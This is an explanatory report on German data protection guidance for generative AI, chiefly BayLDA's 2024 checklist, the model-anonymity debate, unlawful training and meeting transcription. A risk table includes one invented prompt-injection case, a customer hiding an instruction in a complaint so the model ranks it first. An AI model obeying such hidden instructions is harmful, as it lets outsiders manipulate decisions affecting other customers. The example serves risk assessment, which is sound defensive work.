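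The 2024 guide requires a working way to correct false data, but the Datenschutzkonferenz acknowledged in a resolution of 12 December 2025, *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), that correction or deletion might sometimes take disproportionate effort, such as completely retraining a large language model. It asked EU lawmakers to consider equivalent protection for such cases. It also called for new legal bases for developing and operating AI, and for an explicit duty to tell people when an AI system processes their data. The resolution responded to the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the EU's digital laws. The existing duties still apply, but a company that cannot remove a name from a model can now point out that the authorities themselves see no general solution.

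The Datenschutzkonferenz promised in May 2024 to develop the guide further, but it had published no new version by 26 November 2026. Its list of guides for 2026 includes none on AI. The new entries concern hospital information systems, video surveillance in gyms and questions that landlords ask prospective tenants. The next guide it has announced is about protecting computers and mobile devices, according to its press release (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2026).

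Individual authorities have since published their own aids. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Orientierungshilfen-Navigator KI & Datenschutz (ONKIDA)* (2025) is an index that shows where selected guides deal with ten central requirements of data protection law. LfDI Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's *Datenschutzkonformer und digital-souveräner Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz mit beschränktem oder minimalem Risiko* (2026) argues that most guides are complex because they address high-risk systems, and it offers small companies and administrations a simpler one for uses such as summarising texts or running an internal chatbot. This criticism applies only partly to the 2024 guide, which deals with ordinary chatbots and is fairly short. But a small dealership that wants help with a few job references a year still has to work through the same 24 points as a corporation that screens thousands of applicants.

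## What does BayLDA itself tell companies about generative AI?

BayLDA tells companies to treat a chatbot like any other new way of processing personal data, and to check above all whether the provider uses their inputs for its own purposes. Its most detailed advice is a checklist from January 2024, known only in a consultation version. If it is unclear whether a model's training was lawful, a company may still be able to use the model, but it must document its own assessment. An official finding that the training was unlawful normally rules out lawful use. BayLDA has an AI officer and gives AI questions priority, but in 2025 it handled fewer written requests for advice than ever before.

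### The first answers on ChatGPT and Copilot

In December 2023 a Nuremberg discussion group of company data protection officers asked BayLDA what to look out for with ChatGPT, Microsoft Bing Chat Enterprise and Microsoft Copilot. The group wrote that the German authorities had asked the makers of generative AI so many questions that it was hard to tell which points mattered most.

BayLDA's *Fragen und Antworten zur Sitzung des GDD-ERFA-Kreises Nürnberg vom 13.12.2023* (2023) gives the reply on one slide. A company that uses an existing application starts with the same steps as for any new processing. It enters the application in the record of processing activities that the GDPR requires and checks whether it needs an impact assessment. It also settles the contract with the provider and finds a legal basis, which BayLDA expected to be legitimate interest in most cases and consent for sensitive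 data.

BayLDA then named the risks it considered typical of chatbots. Providers tend to use inputs and outputs to improve their products, so the company has to make sure that they use the data only for the agreed purpose. The answers can also harm people, for example through discriminatory text or "hallucinations", false statements that read as fluently as true ones. Such risks can themselves make an impact assessment necessary.

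The group had asked for dos and don'ts, but BayLDA did not compare the three products or approve any of them. The following month, in slides for a talk by its president, Michael Will, BayLDA (2024) said its main focus with AI was the provider's use of inputs for training.

Another answer from the Nuremberg meeting concerned online tools whose provider tracks users for its own purposes. BayLDA could not rule out that the customer is jointly responsible for the tracking, because the customer makes it possible by using the tool, even if it never sees the results. The same argument could also apply to a chatbot provider that trains on its customers' inputs. BayLDA did not draw that conclusion, but the possibility of joint responsibility gives companies another reason to switch such training off.

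Many chatbots come from US providers, so companies also need a valid way to send personal data to the United States. *Next-Level-Bausteine für KI*, a BayLDA flyer with eight short points on AI, describes the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets certified US companies receive data from the EU, as easy to use. By March 2026 BayLDA sounded more cautious. The General Court of the EU had upheld the framework in September 2025, but the claimant had appealed. BayLDA suggested that companies also agree to the European Commission's standard contractual clauses in case the framework is struck down, but warned that a judgment might undermine those clauses too.

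An employer that relies on the framework to send its employees' data to a provider also has to check that the provider's certification covers personnel data, or that its privacy policy promises cooperation with the European authorities. This advice applies to US cloud services in general, and a company buying a chatbot for its staff could easily overlook it.

### The January 2024 checklist

BayLDA announced the flyer and a draft checklist on 24 January 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Bavaria* (2024). The checklist, BayLDA's *Datenschutzkonforme Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), is version 0.9. BayLDA expected to adapt it to German and European positions on AI. The conference's guide and an EDPB opinion have since appeared, but no final version of the checklist is known. BayLDA presents the checklist as good practice and as incomplete, so a company that ticks every box can't be sure it complies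 with the GDPR.

BayLDA distinguishes between training a model and using it. To use a model, a company loads the finished model into an application, often with filters for unwanted inputs and outputs. The two stages often involve different companies and different people's data, and BayLDA wants a legal basis for each stage.

A developer should first check whether anonymous, pseudonymous or synthetic data would be enough. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones, and the developer has to verify that they are anonymous. BayLDA doubts that a commercial company training a large language model for its products can rely on the GDPR's research privileges. Before training, the developer should remove personal details it doesn't need, such as names and credit card numbers, and use written criteria to exclude hate speech, fake news and conspiracy theories.

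BayLDA wants developers to keep complete, tamper-proof copies of web pages that change quickly, such as news sites, because otherwise nobody could establish later what went into the model. But the copies create a second large store of personal data, and BayLDA does not specify how long developers should keep it.

One of BayLDA's examples for the second stage is a mail-order company that uses a language model to judge how serious a customer's complaint is. If the company does this through a provider's cloud service, it should first clarify who has to respond when a customer requests access to, or deletion of, data in the model. BayLDA considered it an open question whether this is the provider's job or the company's.

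The conference's guide deals mainly with choosing and using an application, so the training checks are the biggest addition. BayLDA also goes further on use, where it wants a written risk model based on six goals, borrowed largely from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. A risk arises wherever the application falls short of a goal, and a company that considers a goal irrelevant has to explain why in detail. The retailer's risk model might include these invented cases:

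| Goal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Fairness | The model ranks complaints in faulty German as less urgent |
| Autonomy and control | Staff cannot override a ranking |
| Transparency | Customers do not learn that AI evaluates their complaints |
| Reliability | A customer hides an instruction to the model in a complaint and moves to the top of the list |
| Security | An intruder manipulates the filters |
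| Data protection | The provider uses the complaints to improve its own product |

BayLDA then asks for figures that show whether the company has these risks under control. It concedes that researchers are still looking for suitable measures, so it expects at least a few documented test runs. The retailer could ask experienced staff to rank 300 old complaints and compare their ranking with the model's. This test would reveal frequent errors but probably miss very rare ones, so BayLDA also wants a plan for errors that appear only in live operation.

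Two further demands have no equivalent in the guide. The company should run and document a release test before it starts using the application, and keep a log afterwards. Depending on the risks, the log records each input and output with its time, is stored on a secured server and uses pseudonyms instead of employees' names. If a complaint about a dangerous heater ended up at the bottom of the list, the retailer could use the log to trace why. But the log is also a new collection of customer data, and in a team of three the time of an entry may reveal who was working.

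BayLDA gives unusually practical advice on requests from individuals. If a model reveals someone's data only in response to a particular prompt, the company should ask that person for the prompt. The developer must delete the data if this is technically possible without damaging the model as a whole. If the data appear only with such a prompt, BayLDA suggests training the model further to change its parameters until the unwanted answer disappears. This advice now looks optimistic, because the conference concluded in October 2025 that correcting and deleting data in large language models were largely unsolved problems.

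### Does a model itself contain personal data?

The checklist leaves it to companies to determine whether a model itself contains personal data. If it does, the developer needs a legal basis to pass the model on and the retailer needs one to run it, usually legitimate interest. If it doesn't, data protection law covers only the training data and the finished model's inputs and outputs.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. In its view, a model contains fragments of words and numerical relationships between them, and nobody can simply read information about a person from these. Storing a model would then not count as processing personal data, and people could exercise their rights only over inputs and outputs. Hamburg also concluded that training a model unlawfully does not in itself make using it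 unlawful.

The EDPB took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted on 17 December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain them through prompts. According to BayLDA's summary, a model is not anonymous merely because the personal data in it are not recognisable as such. The controller has to demonstrate anonymity by documenting the measures it took.

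BayLDA's position is much closer to the EDPB's than to Hamburg's. Eleven months before the EDPB's opinion, BayLDA wanted companies to examine the question for each model, and it later welcomed the opinion as initial guidance. The Bavarian State Commissioner, who supervises public bodies, takes a similar position in *KI-Unterstützung bei der Antragsbearbeitung* (2026), which says that an AI system may already contain personal data when the provider delivers it and that the public body must then assess this appropriately.

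Hamburg is right that a model has no entry where one could look a person up, but a model that reliably gives a politician's date of birth must hold that information in some form. It is much less likely to reproduce the illness of a singer mentioned once in a single newsletter. Examining each model therefore seems more accurate than giving one answer for all of them. It is also harder for the retailer in Fürth, which doesn't know the training data or the provider's tests and can prove very little about the model without the provider's help.

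### May a company use a model that was trained unlawfully?

The Irish authority had asked the EDPB four questions: when a model is anonymous, how controllers can justify developing one on the basis of legitimate interest, how they can justify using one on that basis, and what follows for later use if the training was unlawful. The EDPB considers legitimate interest a possible basis for both development and use, depending on the case. BayLDA regards the question about unlawful training as decisive for most of the cases it sees.

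The EDPB gave no blanket answer. According to BayLDA, the retailer must first establish which processing it is responsible for and whether it shares responsibility with the developer. It must then be able to show that its own processing is lawful. An authority examining the case should consider whether the retailer assessed the model before using it, and by what criteria.

BayLDA expects the most important criterion in practice to be whether an authority or a court has found that the developer processed personal data unlawfully. Such a finding will normally make lawful use impossible. But BayLDA also writes that the company has to consider the finding in its overall assessment, for example when it weighs its legitimate interest against the interests of the people concerned, and that the outcome depends on the individual case. A company might therefore still have a defence after such a finding,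 though BayLDA gives no example of one.

ChatGPT was nearly a test case, because the November 2024 decision by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, also concerned the legal basis for its training. BayLDA published its reading of the EDPB opinion four months later, in a chapter that doesn't mention the Italian decision, so it is unclear whether Bavarian companies should have stopped using the models concerned. The decision was later annulled in Rome, so companies no longer have to deal with that finding.

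The weakness of this approach is that, until an authority reaches a formal decision, a developer can keep selling a model whose training may have broken the law, and its customers can keep using it if their paperwork is in order. Formal decisions may remain rare, since the Irish authority handles much of its work on AI informally. But a ban on every model whose training was legally doubtful would harm companies that cannot examine the training data, and it might leave them with few of the well-known models. The retailer would probably be wise to ask the provider about its legal basis, keep the answer on file and make sure that it could switch to another model.

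### Automatic transcription of video meetings

BayLDA's most detailed recent advice on an everyday AI function is about transcribing video meetings. Companies asked about this increasingly often in 2025, as common meeting programs added transcription. Transcription counts as processing personal data even if no recording is saved, because the software has to process the sound at least briefly.

Companies do not always need consent, which BayLDA sees as often impractical at work because employees may feel unable to refuse their employer. A contract is usually unsuitable as a legal basis too, so the remaining option is legitimate interest, which requires the company to weigh its purpose against the interests of the participants.

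A company also has to show that it needs the transcript. Leaving transcription on for every meeting is generally not justified, and ordinary minutes would probably be enough for a short weekly meeting. BayLDA accepts that notes may be less effective in long and complex discussions, in international teams or where a participant needs support because of a disability. To process less data, it recommends live captions that the software does not store. It also says companies should examine additional analysis functions critically and switch them off if necessary.

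Participants must be able to object in a way that works in practice. If someone objects halfway through, the company has to stop processing that person's data from then on. It may also have to remove or anonymise what the software has already lawfully recorded. BayLDA does not explain how to exclude one voice from a running transcript. Unless the software can do this, the company would probably have to switch transcription off for everyone.

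Several companies asked whether a voice is sensitive data, which would largely rule out legitimate interest as a legal basis. BayLDA classifies the voice as biometric data, but the GDPR's stricter rules apply only when someone processes such data to uniquely identify a person. Transcription software normally only needs to tell speakers apart, which it does by converting their voices into lists of numbers and using clues such as the active microphone or the user account. BayLDA's reasoning fits this typical case well, but a program that identified speakers by comparing their voices with stored voice profiles would be much harder to defend on the same grounds.

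The conversation itself may still contain sensitive data. If a team leader mentions a colleague's depression, the company must clean up that passage immediately and not use it further.

BayLDA gives much less advice on newer products. Its annual report for 2025 has no chapter on AI agents, which carry out tasks largely on their own, or on workplace assistants such as Copilot. On its AI page, BayLDA says it will publish its own statements on individual topics, and it refers readers to outside papers in the meantime. A company that wants an agent to read and answer customer emails therefore has to work out most of what data protection law requires from the 2024 checklist and the conference's guides.

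### The advice service and its limits

BayLDA reorganised itself in 2024 around a new AI officer, who is meant to support inspections and give companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, more legal certainty. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz in der Praxis*, Andreas Sachs (2025) introduced himself to members of the chambers of commerce as the AI officer. Sachs, a computer scientist, is also BayLDA's vice-president and heads its unit for cybersecurity and technical data protection.

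Legal questions about AI go to a new digital economy unit. Its head, the lawyer Carolin Loy, is also the press spokeswoman, according to the second part of the webinar (Sachs and Loy, 2025). The unit also handles complaints about online services, and in 2025 it took on new tasks under EU laws on data access and political advertising. BayLDA has named experts on AI, but both have several other jobs.

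BayLDA often tries to reassure companies. In slides for small companies and start-ups, it notes that the GDPR and the AI Act sometimes require little or nothing of them. According to BayLDA (2025), Will wanted practical explanations to counter the idea that data protection is mere bureaucracy. BayLDA also sees ways to save effort. A company can build on its impact assessment for the risk management that the AI Act requires. Its data protection officer can usually coordinate its use of AI too, provided that the officer does not decide whether to use it, but BayLDA considers the two roles too much for one person in a large company.

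Before the reorganisation, BayLDA at times took its offer of general advice off its website and did little more than the law required. It relaunched the service in the second half of 2024 and added AI as a subject, partly because Germany had not yet named an authority for the AI Act. BayLDA requested 47 new posts for the 2024 and 2025 budgets and received 10, which brought it to 43 posts in 2025.

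The figures do not yet show an effect from the relaunch. BayLDA handled 1,274 written requests for advice in 2025, slightly fewer than the 1,311 consultations of 2024 and the lowest number on record. Companies made 660 of the 2025 requests. The count leaves out talks and webinars, which BayLDA offers almost every week, so it understates the advice companies receive. It is unclear whether companies asked for less advice or BayLDA had less time to give it. For 2024, BayLDA blamed a lack of staff rather than a lack of demand. For 2025, it mentions both falling demand and limited resources, and says it gives priority to AI and the prevention of cyberattacks.

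The same staff must also handle complaints and requests for inspections, which rose by 61 per cent to 9,746 in 2025. Few of the additional cases seem to be about AI itself, but BayLDA reports that language models make complaints easier to write and recommend them as a free extra step in disputes over matters such as dismissal or child custody. It gives no figure for such cases, so the size of the effect is unknown.

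BayLDA welcomes that people can now complain more easily, but many complaints drafted with chatbots take longer to process. Some people forward their entire conversation with the chatbot or leave its placeholders blank, and others pass on details it made up. Sixty-two per cent of the formal complaints BayLDA closed in 2025 were still resolved within three months, but the number of unresolved cases kept growing.
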